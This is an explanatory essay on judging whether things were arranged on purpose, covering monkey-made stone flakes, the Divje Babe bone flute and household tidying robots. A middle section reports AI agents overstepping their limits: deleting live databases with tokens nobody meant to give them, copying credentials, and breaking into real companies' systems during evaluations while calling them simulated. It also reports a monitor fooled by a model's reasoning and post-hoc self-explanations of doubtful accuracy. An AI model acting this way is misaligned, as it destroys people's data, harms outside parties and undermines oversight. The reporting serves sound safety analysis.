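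A sharp flake has at least three possible explanations: a natural force, a toolmaker who wanted it, or an animal or person doing something else, such as cracking nuts. Suppose a pile of flakes is 500 times more likely if somebody was cracking nuts or making tools than if only natural forces were at work, with the same figure for each activity. Finding the pile nearly rules out natural forces, but it doesn't change the odds between nut cracking and toolmaking.

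Proffitt and colleagues list five signs that archaeologists look for in combination:

- many pieces in a small area;
- kinds of rock in proportions that don't match the local supply;
- repeated conchoidal flakes;
- overlapping scars on the parent stones;
- suitable angles for removing flakes.

The macaques' stones have most of these. They don't seem to have the second, since the macaques used the local limestone.

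To measure the overlap with human work, the researchers compared the macaque flakes with flakes from sites between 3.3 and about 1.5 million years old. They took random samples from collections of Oldowan tools, an early and widespread type of stone technology, and replaced a growing share of the flakes with macaque ones. They repeated this 1,000 times for each collection and tested when the mixture became statistically different from the original. The share that could be replaced before this happened is given as 30% to 70% in the paper's results section, but as around 20% to 30% in its discussion.

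Both figures partly depend on sample size, because the researchers limited every sample to the size of the smallest collection. If 50% of human flakes and 80% of macaque flakes have a certain trait, replacing 30% of a human collection with macaque flakes raises the share with the trait from 50% to 59%. A test would usually miss this difference with samples of 40 flakes but detect it with samples of 1,000. The replaceable share therefore shows how easily an archaeologist with a small sample could be misled, but it doesn't directly measure how similar the two kinds of flake are.

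Some traits did distinguish the collections. The macaque flakes had less cutting edge for their weight than flakes from any early human site in the comparison, and the macaques had done less to prepare the striking platforms. Bulges and scars appear whatever the striker wanted, because they result from the way stone breaks, but a long cutting edge is useful to someone who wants to cut. A robot could look for similar signs of usefulness. For example, a chair turned towards the reading lamp is well placed for reading, while one pushed back from the table is where its last user happened to leave it.

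The macaque flakes had an average platform angle of 81.3°, with a standard deviation of 18.7°. If the angles follow a bell curve, about 32% are obtuse, so the collection would fail Barnes's test. The comparison is rough because Barnes measured angles on the parent stone's scars, while these were measured on the flakes. An archaeologist could correctly infer from the failure that nobody was making tools, but would be wrong to conclude that the flakes were natural. The threshold might also exclude some real toolmakers, since the macaque angles did not differ significantly from those in five of the 12 Oldowan collections compared.

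### Telling whole collections apart

Yellow-breasted capuchins are a third kind of monkey that makes flakes. In *Flake production*, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) report collecting 357 pieces from 11 of the 125 nut-cracking sites they had identified in one area of Brazil. They conclude that flakes are a universal by-product of pounding with stone hammers and anvils if the rock is uniform enough to break cleanly.

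Single flakes made by monkeys can look like human ones, but collections of them differ. Flakes from macaques and yellow-breasted capuchins vary more in size than Oldowan flakes and have larger platform angles on average. Most of the monkeys' hammerstones lost flakes from only one face, whereas Oldowan toolmakers often worked several faces. Later toolmakers also chose fine-grained rock for flakes and harder rock for hammers, but the yellow-breasted capuchins' hammerstones were no different in size, weight or shape from other stones nearby.

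Comparing whole collections can still mislead. When Proffitt and colleagues plotted collections by several technical traits, the macaque collection fell within the range of the Oldowan. The yellow-breasted capuchin collection fell within the range of the Early Acheulean, a later and more skilled technology. The main reasons were the size of the stones and the number of scars, which probably reflected large pieces of rock and forceful blows more than skill. Proffitt and colleagues conclude that archaeologists need more evidence of intention when a collection also contains many signs of pounding.

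Training a computer to classify flakes wouldn't remove this difficulty by itself. The computer would need labeled examples, and archaeologists would have labeled the ancient flakes using the same traits. Monkey flakes would make better training examples because cameras recorded the monkeys' behavior, but they wouldn't fit either category in a program that sorts flakes only as human or natural.

Hovers points out that accidental flakes are practically unavoidable in a process as complex as early stone-working. So even when archaeologists have shown that someone made tools at a site, they can't assume that the person wanted every flake found there.

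By-products can also become useful. One large flake from the yellow-breasted capuchin sites had marks from later use as a hammer and three smaller chips missing from one edge. Archaeologists normally take such chips as a sign of deliberate reshaping. Nobody saw these chips come off, but Proffitt and colleagues think that a capuchin used the flake as a hammer. If so, the capuchin chose to use the flake, but made it and chipped its edge by accident.

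### Antarctica and a cobble in Kenya

Where a stone is found can matter more than its shape, because the location sets the prior odds that it is a tool. Eren and colleagues describe 14 stones from the Transantarctic Mountains that archaeologists would probably have attributed to early humans if they had been found elsewhere. Some look like flakes or cores, and others like choppers. No early human or other primate lived in Antarctica, so natural forces must have shaped them. This proves that nature can produce such shapes, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many ordinary stones lay around them.

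A stone's location can also make toolmaking seem more likely than it is. At Sare-Abururu in Kenya, excavators found a cobble in five sharp fragments among genuine Oldowan tools. Eren and colleagues think that it broke naturally, probably after the toolmakers had left. A robot could similarly assume that someone had placed every sheet on a desk of carefully sorted papers, when one may have blown in from the next room.

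Context can also add possible makers. The disputed archaeological site of Pedra Furada is near where the bearded capuchins live, and Scientific American suggests that archaeologists may need to reanalyse its stones. Evidence against natural breakage there would have seemed to favour people before anyone had studied the capuchins, but now it could equally favour monkeys.

People may still want an object that formed naturally. Eren and colleagues hypothesize that early humans cut things with naturally sharp stones before they learned to make their own, and that toolmaking began as an attempt to copy those stones. Natural flakes near ancient sites are only weak support for this because they would be there anyway. Cut marks on bones would show that somebody had used a sharp edge, but not who or what had made it. Present use matters more to a robot than origin, as with the garden path that people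 wore by accident, so the robot should leave a beach stone that Alice uses as a doorstop.

### Two bones with holes

Comparing collections helps little when only one object of its kind is known. In 1995 excavators at Divje Babe, a cave in Slovenia, found the thighbone of a young cave bear with two complete holes and two partial ones. It lay near a hearth, in a layer that also held Neanderthal tools. Later dating put the layer at 50,000 to 60,000 years old. If Neanderthals made the holes to play the bone, it is the oldest known musical instrument.

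Sceptics proposed that a carnivore had bitten through the bone. Some suggested a cave bear, while Diedrich (2015), in *'Neanderthal bone flutes'*, blamed hyenas. He compared bones from 15 caves and reported carnivore damage on about 80% of cub bones in large bear dens. He argued that a hyena's bone-crushing premolars could pierce a cub's thighbone without breaking it because the bone had not fully hardened. He also disputed that Neanderthals had occupied the cave. But hyenas are missing from his list of large carnivores at Divje Babe, which includes lions, leopards and wolves.

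Ivan Turk, who led the excavation, and his colleagues tested the bite explanation. *Experimental Research on the Neanderthal Musical Instrument from Divje Babe I Cave*, written by supporters of the flute, reports that they pressed metal casts of wolf, hyena and bear teeth into 33 fresh brown bear thighbones, 29 of them from young animals. The holes made by the bear canine were similar in size and shape to the two complete holes, but a bear would have had to turn the bone lengthwise in its mouth for each bite. In almost half of the tests on the shaft, the bone split lengthwise. Piercing the bone with a sharp canine took 1.3 to 3.0 kilonewtons, which is barely within the estimated strength of an adult male cave bear.

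These results make a bear less likely, but they don't rule out every carnivore. Pressing a metal tooth into a bone with a machine is different from an animal gnawing it. The paper reports that hyena carnassials, the slicing teeth, left holes that were too elongated, but Diedrich's explanation relies mainly on the premolars.

The researchers also tried to make the holes with copies of tools from the cave. Critics had pointed out that the bone lacked the cut marks that stone tools normally leave. An experimenter chiselled six holes with pointed stone tools, and only three showed cut marks under a microscope. A second method, which finished the hole with a blunt bone punch, left none. The missing cut marks therefore favour carnivore damage over the first method by about 2 to 1, but barely favour it over the second. This answers the critics' objection but doesn't show that anyone used either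 method on this bone.

Supporters also point out that the holes lie in a straight line, though Diedrich disputes this for the holes on one side. If a carnivore makes four holes, and each hole after the first has a one in five chance of lining up with it, all four will line up in about one bone out of 125. The alignment is therefore strong evidence that a person made the holes if excavators chose the bone at random, but much weaker evidence if they noticed it among thousands of gnawed bones because it looked like a flute. A tray of hand-picked eoliths is weak evidence for the same reason.

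The musician Ljuben Dimkaroski got a range of three and a half octaves from a reconstruction of the bone and concluded that somebody had planned the holes for music. But a skilled player can get notes from many tubes with holes in them, and the reconstruction included parts missing from the original. Its playability shows that the bone could have been an instrument. It would be better evidence that someone intended to make one if randomly bitten bones played much worse.

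The flute from Hohle Fels in southern Germany is a useful comparison. *New flutes document the earliest musical tradition in southwestern Germany* (Conard, Malina and Münzel, 2009) reports it along with ivory flutes from the same region. The Los Angeles Times' *35,000-year-old flute is oldest known musical instrument* describes the marks left when it was made.

| | Divje Babe | Hohle Fels |
|---|---|---|
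| Material | Thighbone of a young cave bear | Bone of a griffon vulture |
| Age | 50,000 to 60,000 years | More than 35,000 years |
| Holes | Two complete, two partial | Five |
| Signs of work | No cut marks from stone tools | Two V-shaped notches at one end, fine lines near the finger holes |
| Similar finds | Other cave bear bones with disputed holes | Other flutes in the region, some of ivory |

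Carnivores are unlikely to have made the notches at Hohle Fels and even less likely to have made the ivory flutes, since mammoth ivory is mostly solid and somebody had to hollow it out. Excavators are also unlikely to have misread one odd bone, because several flutes come from the same region. The archaeologist April Nowell was among those who accepted the German find, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *World's oldest musical instrument found*. She had co-written a 1998 paper attributing the holes in the Divje Babe bone from Slovenia to carnivores, so her objection to that bone did not come from a general reluctance to recognize ancient flutes.

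Opinion on the Divje Babe bone remains divided. National Geographic (2015) reported that most palaeoanthropologists thought a carnivore had chewed it. The National Museum of Slovenia, in *Neanderthal flute*, presents it as an instrument and says bites could not have made the holes. Matija Turk, an archaeologist at the institute that excavated the cave, said in the Slovenske novice article *To je slovenska piščal, ki je osupnila svet* that it is the only instrument so far attributed to Neanderthals, but that he expects more to turn up. A second bone with similar holes and clear tool marks would do more to settle the question than further tests on the first.

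A household robot has an easier version of this problem, because it can often find more examples in the same house. Suppose it is repainting Alice's kitchen and finds four small holes in the back of a cupboard door. Beetles or a drill could have made them. If every other door has four holes in the same places, somebody almost certainly drilled them. But they may be left over from racks that Alice took down years ago, in which case she might be glad to have them filled.

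## A deleted company database and a misconfigured test: access nobody meant to give

Before filling the holes in Alice's cupboard door, a robot can check the other doors or ask her. Software agents often have better evidence, because computers keep records of who created things and when. In several incidents in 2026, agents acted without checking and deleted or broke into systems that people wanted left alone. Some used access that nobody had meant to give them, and others mistook a working system for a copy or simulation.

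### A token made for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes.

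The agent came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do this, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume.

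Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known. Railway did not let customers limit a token to particular operations, and it carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

Press reports differ from this account in places. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the agent access to the production environment (the live system), whereas Crane describes a staging task and a token that the agent searched for. Using deliberately granted access would have been a smaller misjudgement by the agent. Crane's version is first-hand and more detailed, though he was building a case against Cursor and Railway. He wrote in his post that the company fell back on a three-month-old backup, but five days later Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor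 goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane and Railway said the data had been restored.

The agent acted as though it was allowed to use any token that worked. But every Railway token had full powers, so this one would have worked whether Crane wanted agents to delete volumes or had never thought about it. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, as it was for the load-bearing pillar. Crane could decide whether to have a token but couldn't limit its powers, so for him their breadth was unchangeable.

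On a service that lets owners limit what a token can do, giving an agent a broad token would be some evidence of permission. Suppose that owners who want an agent to delete storage give it a broad token 90% of the time, and that other owners do so 10% of the time out of carelessness. The likelihood ratio is then 9 in favor of permission. Finding the token in an unrelated file would still count against permission, since people normally give an agent a token directly when they want the agent to use it.

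### An explanation written afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as the agent's statement on the record. The reply is also the main evidence that the agent thought the volume was part of a disposable test copy. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* recommends some skepticism because some of the details come from the chatbot.

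A language model asked to explain itself afterwards can use the record of its actions, its rules and the accusing question to write a plausible explanation, whether or not that explanation matches what produced the command. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the question. Researchers paused a recording in which Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a real company and asked the model whether it had authorization. It said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

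The PocketOS agent may have described its mistake correctly, but it would probably have written something similar even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. The command it ran and the file where it found the token are better evidence than its account, and they are enough to show that a constraint was missing.

### Duplicates and originals on one list

Two months earlier, DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, lost the platform behind its courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, writes that he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed both projects with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it has built in a state file.

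On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev started work on a new computer but had left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it, then told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.

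The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time, it proposed using Terraform's command for destroying everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and agreed. The file now listed the live course platform, so the command deleted it, along with two and a half years of homework and projects and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the database a day later.

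Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was real. According to Grigorev's more specific account, the missing list led to the duplicates, but the loss happened when the old list replaced the newer one. If the newer list had stayed in place, the same command would presumably have removed only the duplicates.

Grigorev had told this agent the limit, but it misjudged which things the limit protected. It reasoned that Terraform should remove what Terraform had built, but Terraform had built both the duplicates and the platform. The agent could have told them apart by age, since the duplicates were only about an hour old. Archaeologists similarly use weathering to distinguish fresh scars on a stone from old ones.

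Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands. He had also combined the two projects to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

### A slip over the home folder

In July, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. Most of these cases seem to have a different cause. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. Most commonly, the model tried to change HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened when users had given the model full access and turned off the sandbox, which restricts what it can reach.

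An agent that makes this slip may know that people want to keep their personal files. It means to delete its own temporary folder but gets the location wrong. The files are lost, just as they would be with a missing constraint, but the agent has not mistaken a deliberate arrangement for an accident, so a better understanding of its user's wishes would not have saved them.

Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" allows for other causes. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) mentions the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a live database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had requested. Confusion over a folder's location does not obviously explain this loss.

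OpenAI had already described GPT-5.6's errors of judgement in the model's system card, a report on its safety. The model tended to assume that it could do anything its user had not clearly prohibited. In one case, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared hardware. The model could not find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 seriously misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, though still at a low rate.

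Another case resembles the PocketOS token. A user asked GPT-5.6 to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read its files. The model searched hidden stores of login credentials on one machine and copied some to another. Programs save these credentials for convenience when somebody logs in, so their presence is a by-product of that login and does not show that the person wanted an agent to copy them to another machine.

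### A real company with a fictional name

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to test how well its models can attack computer systems. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises.

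Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search afterwards found nothing else as serious. Altogether, four models reached real outside systems in seven runs.

Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model found that company's website after failing to solve the exercise. It recognized that the company was real but took the similar name and the open connection as signs that the company was part of the exercise. It then broke in, copied user data and changed some of it.

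An open connection may be accidental. Suppose that in 100,000 such exercises, the organizers arrange for a real company to serve as a target in 10, and a mistake exposes an unrelated company in 100. A company that the model can reach is then ten times as likely to be exposed by mistake as by arrangement. Organizers who had arranged a target on the internet would also rarely tell the model that it had no internet access. If the model is told this in 1 of the 10 arranged exercises and in all 100 faulty ones, then hearing it raises the odds of a mistake to 100 to 1.

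Opus 4.7 was much more confident than that. When the researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company working with the organizers and 27% to something built for the exercise. It gave 25% to an unrelated company, so even by its own estimate it risked attacking a company that had no part in the exercise.

The researchers also reran parts of the recording with extra evidence added, to see what would stop the model. The table shows the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system.

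| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Did something more intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none, since the model already believed it. The notice didn't block access, but it showed what the owner wanted. The model had no such notice in the original run, and it considered who owned the system or whether it had authorization in only 1.5% of reruns.

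### Real systems taken for a simulation

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing the internet as simulated. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

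Mythos 5 had some reason to suspect a simulation. Anthropic had told it that it was in one, and people who build such tests often include realistic details. Many of its training environments were also simulated, which Anthropic thinks may bias it towards assuming a simulation whenever it is unsure. But the model treated each new sign that the environment was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, and an elaborate simulation is less likely than a simple one.

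Suppose the model begins at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation and then finds ten features of the real internet, each of which a simulation would reproduce half the time. The chance of a simulation having all ten is about 1 in 1,000, so the odds become roughly 10 to 1 that the internet is real. Those odds are somewhat too high, because a builder who copies one feature carefully will probably copy others too.

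But false belief does not fully explain what the model did. In some reruns, the researchers added evidence that its surroundings were real just before it committed to its plan. This raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet always kept it from uploading the package by its original route.

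At one point the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. Neither figure would justify continuing. At 5%, stopping is the better choice if harming a real system is more than 19 times as bad as abandoning a simulated exercise. At 1%, the threshold is 99 times, and breaking into a stranger's systems is surely more than 99 times as bad as failing a test.

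An internal research model made a similar mistake, though it checked more. It tested whether the internet was real and decided it was inside a sealed replica. It attacked an unrelated company's systems, then recognized the company and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this cautiously encouraging. But when the researchers later reran the recording from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

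The exercise had become impossible because the intended target had shut down. In another set of reruns, the researchers let the model end an impossible exercise without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it. An agent that treats being unable to quit as an order to continue has inferred a constraint that nobody set, although Anthropic's account doesn't show that this model reasoned that way. The model kept going and broke into a third party's machine, so it still lacked the constraint it needed.

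Anthropic changed its diagnosis between the two reports. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it regretted relying on those statements and identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness.

### Tighter access or better judgement

Many people who responded to these incidents wanted to fix the infrastructure. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that hosting providers should enforce limits themselves through access tokens with narrower permissions, confirmations that an agent cannot complete, and backups stored elsewhere. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains why limits on access matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. The Next Web's *Anthropic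 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the test incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner built all the exercises.

The best argument for this view is that a barrier works whatever the agent's reasoning. A sandbox protects a home folder from slips as well as misjudgements. Vaughan reports that none of the July deletions happened while the sandbox or approval prompts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were on. This suggests that the protections helped, but nobody can calculate how much safer the sandbox was without knowing how many people used each mode. Backups also help, because deleted data can be restored from them.

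Safe settings often exist. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can change files only in the folder where it is working. Users turn off such limits when the limits get in their way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) calls this a dilemma between safety and autonomy. Grigorev's agent, for example, could not have removed the duplicates without permission to delete things.

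Barriers also fail when the people responsible for them are mistaken about them. Crane did not know what his token could do, and Anthropic thought its test network was closed. Anthropic's researchers believe that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but they also want Claude to behave well when isolation fails.

These two protections are less independent than they look. Suppose that isolation fails in 1% of tests and that a model with an open connection misjudges its situation 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both occur in one test in 1,000. But Anthropic wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, and told them so. If that raises the chance of misjudgement to 80%, both failures occur in one test in 125. Anthropic thinks that simply listing the systems in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

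Reminders about scope become less effective after a few turns. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to use only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% if it had come three turns earlier. The PocketOS agent also had a written rule against destructive commands. A rule that the software enforces at the moment of deletion doesn't depend on the agent's attention.

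Monitoring software can provide that enforcement, but it too has to judge what is real. In Anthropic's tests, the filter that blocks risky actions in Claude Code would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. A separate monitor, which reviews recordings afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning but only about 1% when it could, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor.

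Training can improve the agent's own judgement. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

Making an agent more careful can also make it infer limits that nobody wants. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks where the right response was to accept failure. Worried that this made the model lazy, Anthropic trained another version without those tasks and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, although it did slightly worse in alignment tests. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake, and no longer thinks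 they were a particular cause of the laziness.

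## Objects and files that may be out of place: judging by common knowledge

Most household robots and software agents compare what they find with what they have learned about where things usually belong, and treat a mismatch as a mistake to correct. Few reconstruct the past as RLSP does. Comparing is quick and works for a milk carton on the sofa, but it is less reliable in homes where people have their own reasons for putting things in odd places.

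### Learning what a tidy room looks like

*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that tidies rooms it has never seen, without instructions. A detector classifies each object as in or out of place. For each misplaced object, a second network predicts what type of surface it belongs on, using a stored record of how objects were arranged in five training houses. A third network predicts where in the room to look for such a surface. The robot repeats these steps until the detector finds nothing else to move.

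To create examples of misplaced objects for the detector, the researchers moved some of the objects in tidy simulated rooms to random locations and dropped or pushed them, letting a physics engine determine where they landed. This gave them 8,000 messy rooms for training and 100 for testing.

They scored the detector by average precision, which is 100 if the detector finds every object of a kind without false alarms. On the stricter of two tests, it scored 39 for objects out of place and 54 for objects in place. A version that worked from perfect descriptions of the scene instead of camera images scored 85 and 96. Most of the errors therefore came from recognizing what was in the room rather than from judging where things belong.

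But in these rooms, random forces had displaced every object that was out of place, and everything else was where the designers had put it. A detector trained this way can't learn to distinguish an accident from an unusual choice, because its training data contain no unusual choices. Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that random mess may not resemble the mess in people's homes.

In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) used people's opinions instead of designers' defaults to decide where objects belong. They asked 372 people where each of 268 kinds of object would be in a tidy house and in an untidy one. Ten people judged each combination of object and room. An object counted as correctly placed if more than half of them thought it belonged there, and as misplaced if more than half expected to find it there only in an untidy house.

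The simulated robot explored a house containing seven to ten of these objects, three to five of them misplaced. A language model scored how well each object suited each surface, and the robot moved any object whose score fell below a threshold. The table shows results for kinds of objects the model had seen in training.

| What the researchers gave the robot | Objects placed correctly | Houses left fully tidy |
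|---|---|---|
| The annotators' answers and a full map | 100% | 100% |
| The annotators' answers only | 64% | 35% |
| A full map only | 44% | 4% |
| Neither | 30% | 1% |

The unaided robot correctly placed 23% of objects of kinds that were new to the model. Fully tidy houses are rare because errors accumulate. If a robot gets each of four objects right 44% of the time, it gets all four right about 4% of the time. In some runs the robot kept moving objects before it had come across any misplaced ones, so everything it moved had been in the right place.

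The threshold affects how often this happens. Kant and colleagues chose the value with the best F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms. A designer who would rather leave some clutter than disturb a deliberate arrangement would choose a lower threshold, so that the robot moved only the objects that suited their surroundings worst.

Even when the robot had all the answers, on average only 65% of annotators agreed with each of its placements. Agreement was lowest for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in many different places. So a robot that follows the majority will often be wrong about a particular household, however well it has learned what most people think.

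### A tap shoe on the bookshelf

Suppose Alice keeps a worn tap shoe on a bookshelf because it belonged to her grandmother. Hardly anyone keeps shoes on bookshelves, so a robot that judges by common knowledge takes the shoe to the rack by the door.

The robot has considered how often people want a shoe on a bookshelf, but it also needs to consider how often a shoe ends up there when nobody wants it to. Suppose that at any moment one shoe in 1,000 is on a bookshelf as a keepsake, and one in 10,000 is there because someone put it down and forgot it. The odds are then 10 to 1 that a shoe found on a bookshelf is there on purpose. The other 99.9% of shoes, which are in cupboards and hallways, don't affect these odds.

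A shoe in the middle of the hall is an ordinary sight, but it is probably there by accident. The rarity of an object's position does not show whether somebody chose it, because accidents also put things in some places more often than in others.

A detector trained on random mess would get this example badly wrong. If the simulator places 5% of displaced shoes on bookshelves, and no shoe starts on one, every shoe on a bookshelf in the training data is an accident. Real accidents depend on people's habits, and people rarely drop shoes at shoulder height, so a real shoe on a bookshelf was probably put there deliberately.

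### Learning one household's habits

The simplest remedy is for Alice to tell the robot. Sarch and colleagues tested this with alarm clocks, which often stand on desks in their simulator. They trained the detector a little further on a sentence describing an alarm clock on a desk, labelled as out of place. In three test rooms, the detector's estimated probability that the clock was out of place rose from 8–12% to 62–76%. But a rule like this applies to a whole category, so if Alice taught the robot that shoes belong on bookshelves, it would also leave her muddy trainers there.

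A robot can also learn from how someone has already arranged their things. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, trained a network called NeatNet on arrangements by 67 people and tested it on eight others. One half of the network compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers that represents their preferences. The other half predicts from those numbers where the person would put each object. Training minimizes

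(predicted positions − actual positions)² + β × KL

The second term is the KL divergence between the network's estimate of the person's preferences and a standard normal distribution. It discourages the network from giving each person an unrelated set of numbers, so people with similar habits get similar ones. One number might reflect whether someone is left-handed, which affects where they put several objects.

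The test users rated the results from 0 (untidy) to 10 (perfectly tidy). On a dining table and an office desk, NeatNet averaged 9.0, compared with 7.4 for the best method that ignored individual preferences. Knowing the person helped with some objects much more than others. For a fork that NeatNet had not seen the user place, its average error was 1.2 cm, compared with 15.1 cm when using other people's average position. For a plate, the average position was slightly better, with an error of 1.6 cm compared with NeatNet's 2.0 cm.

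*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues more generally that a robot needs to learn a resident's habits only for objects whose location depends on who lives there, since other objects have much the same place in every home. This saves effort, but a robot that decided by category would miss Alice's tap shoe, because most people keep their shoes in similar places.

NeatNet has trouble with the tap shoe for a different reason. On the dining table, users rated its reconstruction of their arrangement 9.1 and the arrangement itself 8.6. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that people place things imprecisely and that NeatNet corrects this using what it has learned from others. This helps when a fork is slightly crooked, but the network cannot distinguish a careless deviation from a deliberate one that nobody else in the data shares, so it may correct both.

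It also learns from arrangements that people made when asked to tidy a scene, so every object was more or less where its owner wanted it. A robot in a lived-in house can't rely on that. If it learned from the room of Bob, who is too busy to clean, it would learn to reproduce his mess.

In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) point out that earlier methods usually assume the room is already arranged correctly. Their own tests include rooms where some objects are in the wrong place. They also let the robot decide that an object belongs on none of the available furniture, whereas earlier systems had to find a place for every object.

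The APOLLO system trains a small model on a few examples of one person's arrangements in one room. When the scores of the model's best options are too close, APOLLO passes the decision to a large language model. Common knowledge therefore affects decisions mainly where the evidence about the person is unclear, and most decisions can be made on the robot's own computer.

Collin and Ayub report better results than earlier systems based on language models, but a language model invented all 30 users in their tests, based on ten styles such as "cluttercore", which means keeping as much as possible on display. The researchers warn against treating the data as validated human preferences. The invented users follow their principles consistently, so the tests don't cover people who make exceptions to their own habits, such as someone who keeps every shoe but one by the door.

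*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) tries to make the reasons for an arrangement explicit. It scores placements on spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense factors, and a planner combines the scores. This could help a robot explain why it moved something. Sentimental value is not one of the four factors, so the robot would have to treat Alice's reason as a habit.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, measured how much a model gains from watching a particular person. They showed models three episodes of a simulated user's behaviour and a new, vague instruction, and asked which of the user's preferences applied. GPT-5.5, which received the episodes as written logs, named the right preference about where things go or how to handle them 92% of the time, compared with 82% without the episodes. For preferences about the order of tasks, it was right 78% of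 the time with the episodes and 19% without them.

Common knowledge thus helps a lot in judging placement but very little in judging order. It can't settle choices between equally sensible options, such as keeping eggs in the fridge or the pantry. The 82% figure may also overstate how well it works, because the researchers defined the preferences themselves and probably favoured ones that make sense to most people.

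Perception still limits performance here, as it did for TIDEE. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, identified 63% of the placement preferences. When the researchers told the models what the user preferred, the best ones planned these tasks almost without error, so the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted.

### Limits an agent could have found by looking

Software agents also rely on common knowledge, and may act on it without checking their surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence*, a February 2026 benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, has 205 scenarios set on a simulated phone, and 56 of them concern irreversible harm. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on those 56, meeting every requirement in half of them. GPT-5.2-pro had the best overall score, 48.3%.

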